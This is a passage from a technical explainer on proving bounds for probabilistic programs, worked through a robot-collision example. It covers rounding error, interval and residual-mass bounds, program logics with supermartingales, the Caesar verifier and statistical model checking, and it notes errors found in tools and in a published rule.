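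Ordinary rounding is less of a problem, provided no weight is negative. When a computer multiplies two positive numbers, the relative error of the product is at most the sum of their relative errors plus two rounding units, each about 10^−16. When it adds them, the relative error of the sum is at most the larger of the two errors plus one unit. For a decision diagram with n variables whose weights each sum to 1, Bryant proves that the relative error of the result is at most 4n − 2 units. For the 102 variables of the robot's capped loop, this is less than 10^−13, so the computed 0.0249 plus that margin is a sound upper bound. Even with 10 million variables and arbitrary non-negative weights, at least eight digits are correct.

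The error limit matters because the usual standard of accuracy is much lower. In the 2020 model counting competition, an answer counted as correct if it was within 10% of the reference value. Organisers have since tightened this to 0.1%. The robot's collision probability is only 2% below its limit, so a tool accurate only to within 10% could not show that the probability is below the limit.

Subtraction removes the guarantee. Suppose the engineer computes the probability that a shift lasts more than 170 rounds by subtracting the probabilities of all the shorter shifts from 1. The true answer is about 1.4 × 10^−17, which is smaller than the gap between 1 and the next lower double-precision number, so the computer returns zero or rounding error. Computing 0.796 to the power 170 directly gives an answer correct to many digits. Methods that condition a generating function by subtracting terms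 can have the same problem.

Fractions of whole numbers avoid rounding, but they are slow and can use too much memory. In Bryant's tests, they took an average of 182 seconds per evaluation, compared with 2 seconds for the extended floating-point format, and ran out of memory in 50 of the 1,000 cases. For formulas with both positive and negative weights, he therefore starts with interval arithmetic, which stores a lower and an upper limit for every value and rounds them outwards. If the final interval is too wide, the program repeats the calculation with more digits and uses fractions only as a last resort. An interval whose upper end is below 0.025 is enough to support a safety claim that the probability is below 0.025.

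## Bounding the probability from both sides

Exact methods often fail when a program has unbounded loops or continuous values, but software may still be able to prove that a probability lies between two limits. To support a safety claim about a whole shift, the upper limit only has to be below the permitted probability. The lower limit shows how much further the upper limit might be reduced. A claim about a posterior requires both limits.

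### Unrolling the loop

The simplest method is unrolling, which runs the loop a fixed number of times and counts unfinished runs as possible failures. It already proved the robot's claim after 34 rounds, and the table shows how quickly the gap between the upper and lower bounds shrinks.

| Rounds | Collisions so far (lower limit) | Unfinished weight | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0220 | 0.1021 | 0.1241 |
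| 20 | 0.0243 | 0.0104 | 0.0347 |
| 40 | 0.02451 | 0.00011 | 0.02462 |

Only the last row proves the claim of 0.025. Ten rounds would be enough to refute a claim of 0.02, because the lower limit is above 0.02 by then.

Zaiser and colleagues call the unfinished weight the residual mass. They prove that the limits are sound for every program in their language, because running a program never increases its total weight. They also prove that the limits converge if the program stops with probability 1. They believe nobody had described the idea before, but *Guaranteed Bounds for Posterior Inference in Universal Probabilistic Programming* credits an earlier tool by Sankaranarayanan and colleagues with the same addition for programs without conditioning. The newer work extends it to posteriors.

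### Limits on a ratio

A posterior probability is a ratio, so bounding it requires limits on both its numerator and its denominator. Suppose a tool has proved that, among the runs that agree with the data, those that end in failure have a total weight between 0.10 and 0.12, and those that end safely have a total weight between 0.70 and 0.80. The posterior probability of failure is highest when the weights are 0.12 and 0.70, which gives 0.12 / 0.82, or about 0.146. It is lowest when they are 0.10 and 0.80, which gives 0.10 / 0.90, or about 0.111.

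These limits are tighter than those from dividing by the normalising constant. The constant lies between 0.80 and 0.92, which gives a wider interval of 0.109 to 0.150. It is wider because the calculation allows the failure weight to be 0.12 in the numerator and 0.10 in the denominator at the same time.

Zaiser and colleagues use the normalising constant in their formula, which can make the upper limit needlessly loose. In their example, someone throws a die until it shows 6, given that every throw is even. They follow the first two throws, which leaves a residual mass of 1/9. Their formula then puts the probability that the game lasted one throw between 1/2 and 5/4, although no probability can exceed 1. Bounding the one-throw runs and the longer runs separately lowers the upper limit to 5/6. The true value is 2/3, and following more throws tightens both pairs of bounds.

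### Boxes of runs

Continuous values need a different treatment because no finite list covers them all. GuBPI, the tool from *Guaranteed Bounds for Posterior Inference in Universal Probabilistic Programming*, groups runs into boxes. The random numbers a run draws, each between 0 and 1, determine everything it does. An interval trace describes a box of runs by replacing each of these numbers with an interval. The probability of the box is the product of the intervals' widths.

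GuBPI then runs the program on the intervals themselves. For example, adding a number between 1 and 2 to a number between 3 and 5 gives a number between 4 and 7. Each box ends up with a range of possible results and a range of possible weights. For the lower limit, the tool takes boxes that don't overlap, keeps those whose range of results lies entirely within the event, and adds up each box's probability times its lowest weight. For the upper limit, the boxes have to cover all runs, apart from a set of probability zero. The tool keeps every box whose range of results overlaps the event, and adds up each box's probability times its highest weight. Both limits are sound because every run's result and weight fall within the ranges for its box.

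The sensor that misses an obstacle at distance x with probability x/10 is a good test because PSI computes the exact probability that a missed obstacle was more than half a metre away, which is 3/4. With ten intervals of 10 centimetres, the probability that the obstacle is beyond half a metre and is missed lies between 0.035 and 0.040, and the probability that it is nearer and is missed lies between 0.010 and 0.015. The posterior probability is therefore between 0.70 and 0.80. A hundred intervals narrow this range to between 0.745 and 0.755.

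The limits come arbitrarily close to the true value if the program meets three conditions:

- It stops with probability 1.
- Its basic operations are continuous within boxes, and boxes can also approximate the set of inputs that lead to any given range of outputs.
- It uses each random value at most once in any branch condition, score or returned result.

The last condition is necessary because interval arithmetic treats two occurrences of a variable as unrelated. If x is between 0.4 and 0.5, the computed range for x − x is −0.1 to 0.1, so a branch that depends on the sign of x − x stays undecided however narrow the interval is. When a program violates these conditions, the bounds are still sound but may stop improving.

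The upper limit can also need infinitely many boxes to converge. If the weight of a run is unbounded, any finite collection of boxes includes at least one in which the weight is unbounded, so the upper limit is infinite.

### Cutting off recursion

GuBPI cannot follow a recursive program forever, so it explores every branch up to a depth that the user sets. It then replaces each remaining recursive call with two intervals, one for the call's result and one for the factor by which it multiplies the run's weight. A type system finds these intervals by starting with small ones and enlarging them until they are consistent with the function's code. If an endpoint keeps growing, the system replaces it with infinity so that the search ends.

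Such crude intervals can be useful. In the tool's hardest example, a pedestrian starts between 0 and 3 kilometres from home and repeatedly walks up to 1 kilometre in a random direction until they get home. The task is to infer where the walk began from a step counter that shows a total of 1.1 kilometres, with a Gaussian error of 0.1 kilometres. For an unfinished walk, the type system establishes only that the remaining distance is at least zero. But if the pedestrian has already walked 2 kilometres, the final total will be at least 2, so the density of a reading of 1.1 is at most about 10^−17. That walk therefore adds almost nothing to the upper limit, even if it is far from over.

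The robot's shift has no observation at the end to reduce the weight of unfinished runs. The type system could establish only that a shift ends either safely or in a collision, with a weight of 1, so GuBPI's limits would be no better than those from unrolling.

When a program's branch conditions are linear, GuBPI can avoid dividing the range of each random value into intervals. Suppose two distances are uniform between 0 and 1 metre, and we want the probability that they add up to less than 1 metre. Using ten intervals for each distance gives limits of 0.45 and 0.55, because the line where the distances add up to exactly 1 metre cuts through ten of the hundred boxes. GuBPI can instead compute the area below that line directly, which gives 0.5.

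### The wrong answer from Pyro

GuBPI took 84 minutes on the pedestrian example. Its developers had also sampled the posterior using importance sampling in a language called Anglican and Pyro's version of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the method that Stan uses. The two histograms clearly disagreed. Only Anglican's samples were consistent with GuBPI's limits, so Pyro's answer was wrong.

The usual checks would not have settled the matter. The developers ran ten series of 1,000 samples in Pyro and discarded those in which the algorithm accepted less than 1% of its proposed moves. In the remaining series it accepted more than half, which would normally be reassuring. They also tried simulation-based calibration, which repeatedly generates data from known values and checks whether inference recovers them with the right frequencies. This test was still inconclusive after 32 hours, and they estimated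 that a usable one would take more than 300.

Zaiser and colleagues later gave a likely cause. Pyro's implementation seems to rely on the undocumented assumption that every run makes the same number of random choices. The pedestrian program breaks this assumption, as would a version of the robot's shift that drew a new continuous distance in every round. An engineer could therefore get a plausible but wrong histogram for such a model and have no reason to doubt it.

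### Tests of the tools, and an error in GuBPI

On 18 queries without conditioning, GuBPI took between 0.2 and 124 seconds and was usually slower than the tool by Sankaranarayanan and colleagues. Its limits were often much tighter. For one query, the older tool gave 0.29 to 1.06 and GuBPI gave 0.3705 to 0.3720. On four queries the two tools' intervals do not overlap, so at least one tool must be wrong. GuBPI's developers discuss three of these four, and a million simulated runs agreed with GuBPI on those three.

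GuBPI also handled six recursive programs in 21 to 192 seconds each. Three came from the examples for PSI, the exact solver, where their loops were capped at a fixed depth. In one of them, the cap produced a spike at 10 that is absent from the original program's distribution. Unlike the cap on the robot's loop, this cap counted unfinished runs as ordinary results.

*Static Posterior Inference of Bayesian Probabilistic Programming via Polynomial Solving* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) avoids following separate paths through a loop. For the pedestrian, the method looks for a polynomial in the current position and the distance walked so far whose expected value does not increase after one more step. Its value at the start is then an upper limit on the expected weight. Polynomials approximate well only over a bounded range, so the method stops a walk once its position or total distance exceeds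 5 kilometres, where the weight is at most 2.1 × 10^−330.

This took 53 minutes on the pedestrian example, compared with 88 for GuBPI on the same machine, and was roughly 3 to 15 times faster on seven other programs. For four of those, GuBPI could prove only that the posterior density was between zero and infinity. The polynomial method also accepts some programs that multiply weights by more than 1 inside a loop. In such programs, repeated multiplication can make the normalising constant infinite. One example stops with probability 1/2 in each round and otherwise triples its weight, so the average weight grows by half with every round.

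Wang and colleagues also found an error in GuBPI. One test program stops with probability 1 and has no scores, so its total weight is exactly 1, but GuBPI gave 0.6981 as the upper limit on that weight. For one query about this program, GuBPI's limits were 0.577 and 0.637, while simulation gave 0.910. The tool had apparently skipped some runs, and its developers fixed the bug. GuBPI's soundness theorem was unaffected, but anyone who relied on the incorrect limits would have had a false guarantee.

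The polynomial method has a similar weakness. Rounding errors in its numerical solvers can make a limit unsound, and for walks that begin nearly 3 kilometres from home, some upper limits were negative. Those limits are plainly false, but a false limit of 0.024 on the robot's collision probability would be much harder to notice.

### Bounds that shrink with every round

Unrolling cannot bound an average. After 40 rounds, about one shift in 9,000 is still in progress, and unrolling doesn't limit how much longer it will last, so it gives no upper limit on the mean length. A second method from Zaiser and colleagues, called geometric bounds, can also put limits on averages and on the probabilities of very large values.

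The method looks for a distribution over the program's states that shrinks by at least a constant factor each time the loop runs. The robot's shift has such a distribution after one round: 0.796 in progress, 0.005 in collisions and 0.199 in safe finishes. Running another round on the part in progress gives 0.796 times each figure. Each round therefore adds 0.796 times the collision probability added by the one before, and the total is 0.005 / (1 − 0.796), or about 0.0245, so the bound here equals the true collision probability.

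Most starting distributions don't shrink in this way, so the method first has to enlarge them. At the start of a shift, all the weight is on "in progress". One round gives "collision" some weight, which exceeds 0.796 times its initial weight of zero. Adding 0.0063 to "collision" and 0.25 to "safe" solves the problem but raises the upper bound on the collision probability to 0.0308. Following one round before looking for a distribution that shrinks (unrolling) removes this excess. More generally, Zaiser and colleagues prove that if a geometric bound exists, unrolling reduces its error exponentially.

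For a variable with no maximum, such as a count of rounds, the method uses distributions that can take any shape up to some number and then fall by a constant factor at each step. Finding such a distribution means solving a system of polynomial inequalities. For a program that counts how often a fair coin lands heads before the first tails, the best upper bound on the mean without unrolling the loop is about 11.09, although the true mean is 1. For this program, a bound that falls almost as fast as the true distribution has to start much higher, so the best bound for large values gives a poor bound on the mean.

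Geometric bounds exist only if the tail of the program's running time shrinks at least geometrically. For example, a random walk that starts at 1, moves up with probability r and down otherwise, and stops at zero has such a bound exactly when r is less than 1/2. The counter that starts at 10 and moves up or down on a fair coin flip until it reaches zero has none. The method also fails to capture some dependencies between variables. If two counters always rise and fall together and both end at zero, the bounds may still allow large final values for each.

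Zaiser and colleagues implemented both methods in a tool called Diabolo. Exact solvers could handle the inequalities for only the simplest programs, so Diabolo tightens the constraints slightly, solves them numerically, and checks the answer with exact fractions. This protects it from the rounding errors that affect the polynomial method. A bound might still exist if the numerical solver finds none. The researchers assembled 43 programs with loops, 29 from the collections of three other tools and 14 of their own, and report that geometric bounds exist for most of the examples they found in the literature. They had already excluded programs that their language cannot express, so the proportion among all published examples would be lower.

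| Method | Programs | What it bounds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual mass, in Diabolo | Whole-number variables, loops, observations that are either true or false | Probabilities | Loose for loops that end slowly |
| Geometric bounds, in Diabolo | The same | Probabilities, averages and tails | A bound may not exist |
| Interval traces, in GuBPI | Recursion, continuous values, scores | Probabilities | Time grows exponentially with the number of random values |
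| Polynomial solving | Loops, continuous values, scores | Probabilities | Rounding errors can make limits unsound |

All four run without an invariant from the user, who may still have to choose settings such as the unrolling depth. They bound the result at the end of a run. *Quantitative Verification of Omega-regular Properties in Probabilistic Programming* (2025) extends posterior inference to properties of the whole run, such as whether a robot always eventually moves again after waiting, and automatically searches for certificates of the bounds.

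### Cost and rare failures

The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of continuous values. Dividing each of six values into ten intervals gives a million boxes. GuBPI took 39 seconds on a model that mixes two Gaussians in one dimension and four hours on a two-dimensional version. Simulation-based calibration found the fault in Pyro's samples for the two-dimensional model in an hour and a half, so computing bounds is not always the faster way to catch an error.

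Branches have a similar effect when a tool follows each path separately, as GuBPI does. Diabolo's residual-mass method merges the robot's many unfinished histories by storing one probability for each state of the variables. Its tables still become large if a program has many variables with wide ranges.

For rare failures, the gap between the limits has to be smaller than the permitted probability. A loop like the robot's gets there easily, since 91 rounds bring the unfinished weight below one in a billion. The counter that follows a fair coin would need about 6 × 10^19 steps to do the same. Using smaller boxes also closes the gap slowly. In the example of two distances, n intervals for each distance leave a gap of 1/n, so a gap of one in a billion takes about a billion boxes even if the tool subdivides only those along the edge of the region. In one of GuBPI's tests, the limits were 0.0000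 and 0.0001 after 67 seconds, which is enough to prove a failure rate of at most one in 10,000 but not a much lower one.

Rare observations cause the same difficulty for a posterior. If the robot's log had a prior probability of one in a million, even 81 rounds would leave an interval about 0.01 wide, too wide to reliably distinguish 0.0245 from 0.025.

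## Proving bounds and termination with program logics

Unrolling the robot's loop took 34 rounds to prove the claim of 0.025. A program logic, a set of rules for deriving facts about a program from its text, can prove the claim from a single round. The engineer guesses a bound, and a short calculation shows whether the loop can exceed it. Program logics can also prove that a program stops, and some bounds depend on this.

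### Working backwards through a round

In Kozen's backward semantics, each piece of code is an expectation transformer, which maps a quantity measured after the code runs to the value expected before it runs. If the quantity is 1 after a collision and 0 otherwise, its expected value is the collision probability. Researchers call this expected value the weakest preexpectation and write it wp(C, f), for code C and quantity f. Annabelle McIver and Carroll Morgan developed Kozen's idea further in a 2005 book.

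| Code | Weakest preexpectation of f |
|---|---|
| `x := e` | f, with e in place of x |
| C₁, then C₂ | wp(C₁, wp(C₂, f)) |
| C₁ with probability p, otherwise C₂ | p × wp(C₁, f) + (1 − p) × wp(C₂, f) |
| if b then C₁ else C₂ | wp(C₁, f) in states where b is true, wp(C₂, f) in the others |
| while b do C | the smallest X that equals wp(C, X) where b is true and f elsewhere |

For one round of the robot's shift, let the quantity be 1 after a collision, 0 after a safe finish and x if the shift is still in progress. The calculation starts from the last line of the code:

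1. The final flip ends the shift safely with probability 0.2, so the expected value before it is 0.2 × 0 + 0.8x = 0.8x.
2. Before the collision test, the value is 1 if the robot moves and there is an obstacle, and 0.8x otherwise.
3. The assignment `moves = not report` replaces "the robot moves" with "the sensor reports nothing".
4. If there is an obstacle, the sensor misses it with probability 0.05, which gives 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.8x = 0.05 + 0.76x. If the path is clear, the value is 0.8x whatever the sensor reports.
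5. An obstacle appears with probability 0.1, so the value at the start of the round is 0.1 × (0.05 + 0.76x) + 0.9 × 0.8x = 0.005 + 0.796x.

This is the right-hand side of the equation for the collision probability, and software can repeat the same steps on a much longer program. The loop rule takes the smallest solution of the equation, and x = 0.005 + 0.796x has only one. If the robot instead waits forever, the loop gives the equation x = x, which every probability from 0 to 1 satisfies, and the correct collision probability is the smallest of these, 0.

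### Proving an upper bound

To prove an upper bound, the engineer needs an invariant, which here means a value that one more round does not increase. A guess of 0.0246 works, because

0.005 + 0.796 × 0.0246 = 0.02458

and this is no larger than 0.0246. To see why the check is enough, consider the probability of a collision within n rounds. It is 0 for no rounds, 0.005 for one and 0.00898 for two, and each value comes from putting the previous one into the formula. If one value is at most 0.0246, the next is at most 0.02458. No number of rounds can therefore push the probability above 0.0246, and neither can the limit. This proves the claim of 0.025, and the argument never assumes that the loop stops.

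Kura, Unno and Tsukada (2026), in *Supermartingales for Unique Fixed Points*, call this rule Park induction and illustrate it with a random walk. One can picture the walk as a robot that stands n steps from a ledge. It moves one step closer with probability 1/3 and one step away with probability 2/3, and it falls when n reaches 0. An invariant now has to give a value for every distance. The guess 1/2ⁿ passes, since

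1/3 × 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ + 2/3 × 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ = 1/2ⁿ

A robot that starts one step from the ledge therefore falls with probability at most 1/2.

### Why lower bounds need more

The reversed rule, that a guess is a lower bound if one more round does not decrease it, is unsound. In the ledge example, a guess of 1 for every distance passes the reversed check, because 1/3 + 2/3 = 1, yet the robot does not always fall. The check compares each guess only with the guesses one step later, so it accepts the value 1 even though the robot may wander away forever and never fall.

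For quantities with a maximum, such as probabilities, the reversed rule is valid if the program stops with probability 1. Kozen showed that the loop equation then has only one solution. The robot's shift meets this condition, and one round raises a guess of 0.0245 to 0.024502, so 0.0245 is a lower bound on the collision probability.

The reversed rule can give false lower bounds for quantities that have no maximum. Kura and colleagues give the example of a walk that moves towards zero with probability 2/3 and away from it with probability 1/3. Starting from x, it stops with probability 1, after 3x steps on average. But 3x + 2ˣ − 1 also solves the equation for the expected running time. Applying the reversed rule to that solution would give a lower bound of 1,053 steps on average for a walk from 10, when the correct average is 30.

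Earlier methods usually exclude such solutions by requiring termination and limiting how much the quantity can change in a step. Kura and colleagues instead prove directly that the equation has only one solution below a known upper bound U. The engineer has to find a second function R, finite and never negative, that is at least U plus the expected value of R after the next step. R is then at least the expected total of U over the rest of the run. Since this total is finite, the expected value of U after n steps tends to zero as n grows. Two solutions below U can differ by no more than this expected value, whatever n is, so they are equal. Any guess below U that passes the reversed check is therefore a true lower bound.

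For the ledge, U = 1/2ⁿ and R = (3n + 1)/2ⁿ meet the conditions, so the probability of falling is exactly 1/2ⁿ, even though the walk might never stop. Kura and colleagues state that no earlier approach could prove the exact lower bound in a single proof. Their prototype tool cannot find this proof automatically because it does not handle exponential functions. The rule also cannot prove some exact bounds for programs that stop with probability 1 but have an infinite expected running time, though it can prove lower bounds arbitrarily close to the true value.

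### Proving that a program stops

A ranking supermartingale proves that a program's expected running time is finite. A supermartingale is a quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its current one. The ranking version gives each state a value of at least zero, and the expected value must drop by at least 1 each round until the program stops. For the robot, we can use 5 while the shift is in progress and 0 once it has ended. After one round the expected value is 0.796 × 5 = 3.98, a drop of 1.02. Since each round uses up at least 1 and the total expected drop cannot exceed 5, the shift lasts at most five rounds on average, which confirms the earlier limit.

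No such function exists for the counter that starts at 10 and follows a fair coin to zero, because its expected running time is infinite. The engineer can still prove that it stops with probability 1 by using two weaker conditions. The first is that the counter's expected value never rises, so a counter that starts at 10 has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 1,000. The second is that the counter moves down with probability 1/2 at each step. While it is below 1,000, the next thousand flips therefore have at least a tiny, fixed chance of taking it to zero, so with probability 1 it eventually either stops or reaches 1,000. Its chance of stopping is therefore at least 99%, and repeating the argument with numbers larger than 1,000 brings this bound as close to 100% as we like.

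Termination matters for safety if a run that never ends counts as a failure. Some logics use the largest solution of the loop equation instead of the smallest, which counts endless runs as successes. *A Deductive Verification Infrastructure for Probabilistic Programs* (Schröer, Batz and colleagues, 2023) describes such a proof for Michael Rabin's protocol for sharing a resource. In every round, each competing process flips a coin and drops out on heads, until at most one is left. The protocol fails if all the remaining processes drop out in the same round. The proof establishes that the probability of selecting exactly one process, plus the probability of never finishing, is at least 2/3. A separate proof shows that the protocol stops with probability 1, so the probability of never finishing is zero and the probability of failure is at most 1/3. With two processes, it is exactly 1/3.

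The robot's shift works the same way. The probability s of a safe finish satisfies s = 0.199 + 0.796s, and a guess of 0.975 passes the lower-bound check because substituting it into the right-hand side gives 0.9751, which is larger. Without a termination proof, this shows only that, with probability at least 0.975, a shift either ends safely or never ends. The ranking supermartingale rules out endless shifts, so the total probability of all failures is at most 0.025. If the termination proof were wrong, a robot that sometimes froze in a doorway could meet this bound without finishing its shifts safely that often.

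### A termination rule that its authors found to be unsound

In September 2026, Labbadi, Majumdar and colleagues reported in *Formal Reasoning about Performance Models* that a rule of this kind is unsound. Rupak Majumdar, V. R. Sathiyanarayana and Sadegh Soudjani had published the rule in 2024 in *Necessary and Sufficient Certificates for Almost Sure Reachability*, and all three also co-wrote the 2026 paper. No separate reply or erratum seems to have appeared.

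The 2024 rule is meant to prove that a system reaches a target with probability 1. Like the argument for the counter, it uses two functions. The drift function V must not rise in expectation outside a small region. The variant U is zero only at the target, and the system must always have some chance of lowering it. The required size and probability of the drop may depend on V. Wherever V is at most r, U must fall by at least d(r) with probability at least ε(r).

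The counterexample is a fair random walk on 0, 1, 2, … that always goes back up from 0. The target is a separate state that the walk can never enter. Here V = x and U = 1/2ˣ. From any x above 0, V does not rise in expectation because the walk is fair. From every x, the walk moves up with probability at least 1/2, which lowers U by 1/2ˣ⁺¹. Wherever V is at most r, this drop is at least 1/2ʳ⁺¹. The rule's conditions hold, so the rule wrongly implies that the walk reaches the target.

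A walk that climbs forever from 0 lowers U by 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, and so on. These drops never total more than 1, so U never reaches zero. Labbadi and colleagues repair the rule by making the required drop depend on U instead of V. In the counterexample, U is never more than 1, so the repaired rule requires one minimum drop for the whole walk, but no such minimum exists. They also checked the soundness of their proof system in Lean, a proof assistant that verifies every step of a proof.

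Other researchers had already built on the 2024 rule. *On Certificates for Almost Sure Reachability in Stochastic Systems* (Kordabad, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) restates it as a starting point. *Sum-of-Squares Certificates for Almost-Sure Reachability of Stochastic Polynomial Systems* (2025) uses conditions of the same type, and *Almost Sure Reachability in Continuous-time Stochastic Systems* (2026) adapts them to continuous time. The counterexample does not make every result in these papers false. Kordabad and colleagues, for instance, apply the rule to a random walk whose minimum drop is the same everywhere, which avoids the problem. But anyone who relies on a certificate from this line of work should check it against the repaired conditions.

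The new rule also applies outside ordinary programs. In 1993 Sally Floyd and Van Jacobson found, mainly through simulations, that network routers which send updates at roughly regular intervals can synchronise and cause periodic packet loss. Labbadi and colleagues use the rule to prove that two such routers synchronise with probability 1 if the random variation in their timers is less than half the time needed to process a message. In a safety analysis, such a proof shows that an unwanted event is certain to happen eventually.

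### Runs that never end

If a robot has a collision probability of 0.0245 in each shift and keeps working shifts forever, it will eventually collide with probability 1. A claim about endless operation must therefore either rely on the risk per shift falling over time or concern a different kind of property. Abate and Ichtchenko (2026) give rules for both.

Their rule for safety uses a supermartingale V that is at least 1 in every unsafe state and does not rise in expectation while the system is safe. The probability of ever becoming unsafe is then at most the starting value of V. Suppose the robot's collision probability is at most 0.025 in the first shift, and maintenance halves this limit after every shift, so it is 0.025/2ᵏ after k shifts. Let V be 0.05/2ᵏ after k safe shifts and 1 after a collision. A collision in the next shift adds at most 0.025/2ᵏ to the expected value of V, and a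 safe shift adds at most 0.05/2ᵏ⁺¹. The total is at most 0.05/2ᵏ, so V does not rise in expectation. V starts at 0.05, so the robot has at least a 95% chance of never colliding.

Other properties concern what happens infinitely often, such as whether a robot that waits infinitely often also moves infinitely often. Abate and Ichtchenko study reactivity, a class of properties built from conditions like this one. They illustrate their method by asking whether a gambler at a casino that lends money eventually stays in debt forever. The gambler starts with $1 and bets $1 at a time on a fair coin, but on a worse coin while in debt.

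The proof first shows that a solvent gambler eventually falls into debt, because a fair walk reaches every number with probability 1. It then shows that the chance of recovery is capped below 1. If the worse coin wins with probability 0.45, the chance of getting from −$1 back to zero is 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. Each spell of debt therefore has at least an 18% chance of being permanent, so the gambler eventually stays in debt with probability 1. The general method likewise looks for regions that the system reaches with probability 1 and then leaves with a probability capped below 1. If the property holds only with some probability, the method also bounds the probability of leaving the part of the model where the proof works.

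Earlier supermartingale rules for reactivity could fail to prove a true property. Abate and Ichtchenko prove that, for systems with countably many states, their certificates exist whenever a property holds with probability 1 and, when the probability is lower, give bounds arbitrarily close to it. Their rules do not cover conditioning on a log. *Quantitative Verification of Omega-regular Properties in Probabilistic Programming* combines such conditioning with properties of whole runs. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency supported Abate and Ichtchenko's work through its Safeguarded AI programme.

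### Searching for a certificate

Software usually searches for a certificate by fixing a template, such as a polynomial with unknown coefficients, and solving for the coefficients. Kordabad and colleagues show that this search can fail even when a certificate exists. In one example, a walk on the real line takes steps drawn uniformly from between −1 and 1. The function |x| can serve as a drift function because it does not rise in expectation once the walk is more than 1 from zero. But x² rises by 1/3 in expectation at every step, and no other quadratic works either. Kordabad and colleagues also construct a system that reaches its target with probability 1 and has a drift function that uses a logarithm, but has no polynomial drift function of any degree, so a failed search leaves the claim undecided.

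A neural network can represent many more functions than a fixed template. Training adjusts the network until it meets the supermartingale conditions at a large sample of states. It might still violate a condition between the sampled states, so a separate checker has to prove the conditions for every state, for example by dividing the states into small boxes and bounding the network's output on each. If the check succeeds, the certificate is as valid as one written by hand, regardless of how the network was trained. Labbadi and colleagues cite *Neural continuous-time supermartingale certificates*, by Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2025), as a general framework for constructing such certificates, including proofs that a system reaches a target. The framework covers a class of random systems that change continuously over time.

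### Caesar

Caesar is an open-source verifier that automates much of this reasoning. Schröer and colleagues described it in 2023, and Schröer, Batz and colleagues (2026), in *Caesar*, report on five years of development. The engineer writes the program, the claim and the invariants in a language called HeyVL. The robot's claim looks roughly like this:

```
@wp
coproc shift() -> (collision: Bool)
    pre 0.025
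    post ite(collision, 1, 0)
{
    collision = false
    var running: Bool = true
    @invariant(ite(running, 0.0246, ite(collision, 1, 0)))
    while running {
        var obstacle: Bool = flip(0.1)
        var missed: Bool = flip(0.05)
        var finished: Bool = flip(0.2)
        collision = obstacle && missed
        running = !collision && !finished
    }
}
```

The keyword `coproc` marks an upper bound, and `proc` marks a lower one. The `post` line defines the quantity, with `ite` meaning "if, then, else", and the `pre` line gives the bound on its expected value. Caesar works backwards through the code and produces inequalities such as 0.005 + 0.796 × 0.0246 ≤ 0.0246. It passes these to Z3, a general-purpose solver for logic and arithmetic, so the proof depends on Z3 being correct. Z3 confirms the inequalities, returns a counterexample or stops without an answer.

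A counterexample to an invariant does not refute the claim that the invariant is meant to prove. Suppose the program set `collision` to true after a collision but never reset it. The invariant would then also have to hold in an impossible state, where the shift is still running after a collision. Even if the shift finished safely, `collision` would stay true, so the expected value would be about 0.22. Caesar would reject the invariant even though the claim is true, and the engineer would have to revise the invariant to give the impossible state a higher value.

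To refute an upper bound, Caesar needs a rule that never overstates the true value, such as unrolling. It warns users about combinations of rules and bounds that would make a result unsound. It is easy to confuse whether a rule overstates or understates the true value. In their 2026 paper, Schröer and colleagues mistakenly write that an invariant rule gives a value "at most" the true failure probability, when their own definition requires it to be at least that probability.

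Their main example is a protocol that sends packets over a channel which loses each transmission with probability 0.01. It tries each packet a limited number of times and aborts if every attempt fails. Caesar verifies that the probability of aborting is at most

1 − (1 − 0.01^tries)^packets

With three tries and 100 packets, this is about 0.0001. The formula covers any number of tries and packets, whereas a finite diagram or an unrolled loop covers only the numbers the engineer chose.

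In 2023, the researchers also verified Rabin's protocol and a program that goes through a list but gets stuck at each element with probability 1/2. For a list of ten elements, the program finishes with probability at most 1/2¹⁰, or about 0.001. Like the proof for the ledge, this proof needs an exponential function, and Schröer and colleagues note that such non-linear arithmetic is common in these proofs. Caesar can always decide whether a proposed invariant passes if the program and quantities use only linear arithmetic. The 2026 version can also translate some programs into a form that Storm, a probabilistic model checker, can analyse without invariants. Storm handles finite models directly but needs further techniques to bound infinite ones.

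HeyVL samples only from discrete distributions. Researchers have used Caesar for continuous ones by dividing the range of a random value into slices and taking the highest value of the quantity being bounded in each slice, which gives an upper bound. The 2023 version of Caesar included a prototype front end for the probabilistic guarded command language, a small research language. A model written in Church or Pyro must first be translated into HeyVL, and the proof applies to the original only if both programs define the same probabilities.

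## Simulating with a stated confidence

In statistical model checking, the engineer runs the program many times with independent random choices, counts the failures, and computes an interval for the failure probability. This works for any program that a computer can run, including one that calls an external driving simulator, and it needs neither an invariant nor a translation into Caesar's language. The interval can be wrong, but the engineer chooses the maximum probability of this in advance. This maximum is usually written δ, so δ is 0.01 at 99% confidence.

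The confidence covers only sampling error within the model. If the program assumes too low a miss rate for the robot's sensor, more runs only bring the result closer to the wrong number. The chance of error also grows with the number of claims. Someone who checks ten claims at 99% confidence has up to a 10% chance of at least one wrong interval.

### How many runs

In 1959 Masashi Okamoto proved that, after k runs, the observed failure rate exceeds the true probability by ε or more with probability at most exp(−2kε²). The same limit applies to errors in the other direction. Splitting δ equally between the two gives the number of runs needed:

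k = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

This is also called the Hoeffding bound, after a more general result. For an error of at most 0.005 at 99% confidence, it requires 105,967 runs. The interval for the robot would then be roughly 0.0195 to 0.0295. This range includes values on both sides of 0.025, so we still couldn't tell whether the collision probability is at most 0.025.

A safety claim needs only an upper limit, so the engineer can use ln(1/δ) instead of ln(2/δ). But the true probability is only about 0.00049 below the robot's limit. With ε equal to that gap, the experiment takes about 9.6 million runs at 99% confidence and still succeeds only about half the time, because the observed rate is as likely to fall above the true probability as below it. Unrolling the loop proved the same claim after 34 rounds, without sampling error.

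The textbook normal approximation requires only about 0.54 million runs because it uses the variance of each run, which is about 0.024 for the robot, while Okamoto's formula allows for the largest possible variance, 0.25. However, the approximation treats the number of failures as if it followed a bell curve, so the interval can be wrong more often than stated. In about 8.4% of experiments with 100 shifts, the robot has no collisions, so the estimated variance and the upper limit are both zero. A supposed 95% limit is therefore wrong in more than 8% of 100-shift experiments.

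### The Clopper–Pearson interval

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the exact distribution of the number of failures. Its upper limit is the highest failure probability at which the chance of seeing the observed number of failures or fewer is at least δ. In the earlier experiment, with 245 collisions in 10,000 shifts, the 95% upper limit is about 0.027, compared with 0.0367 from Okamoto's formula.

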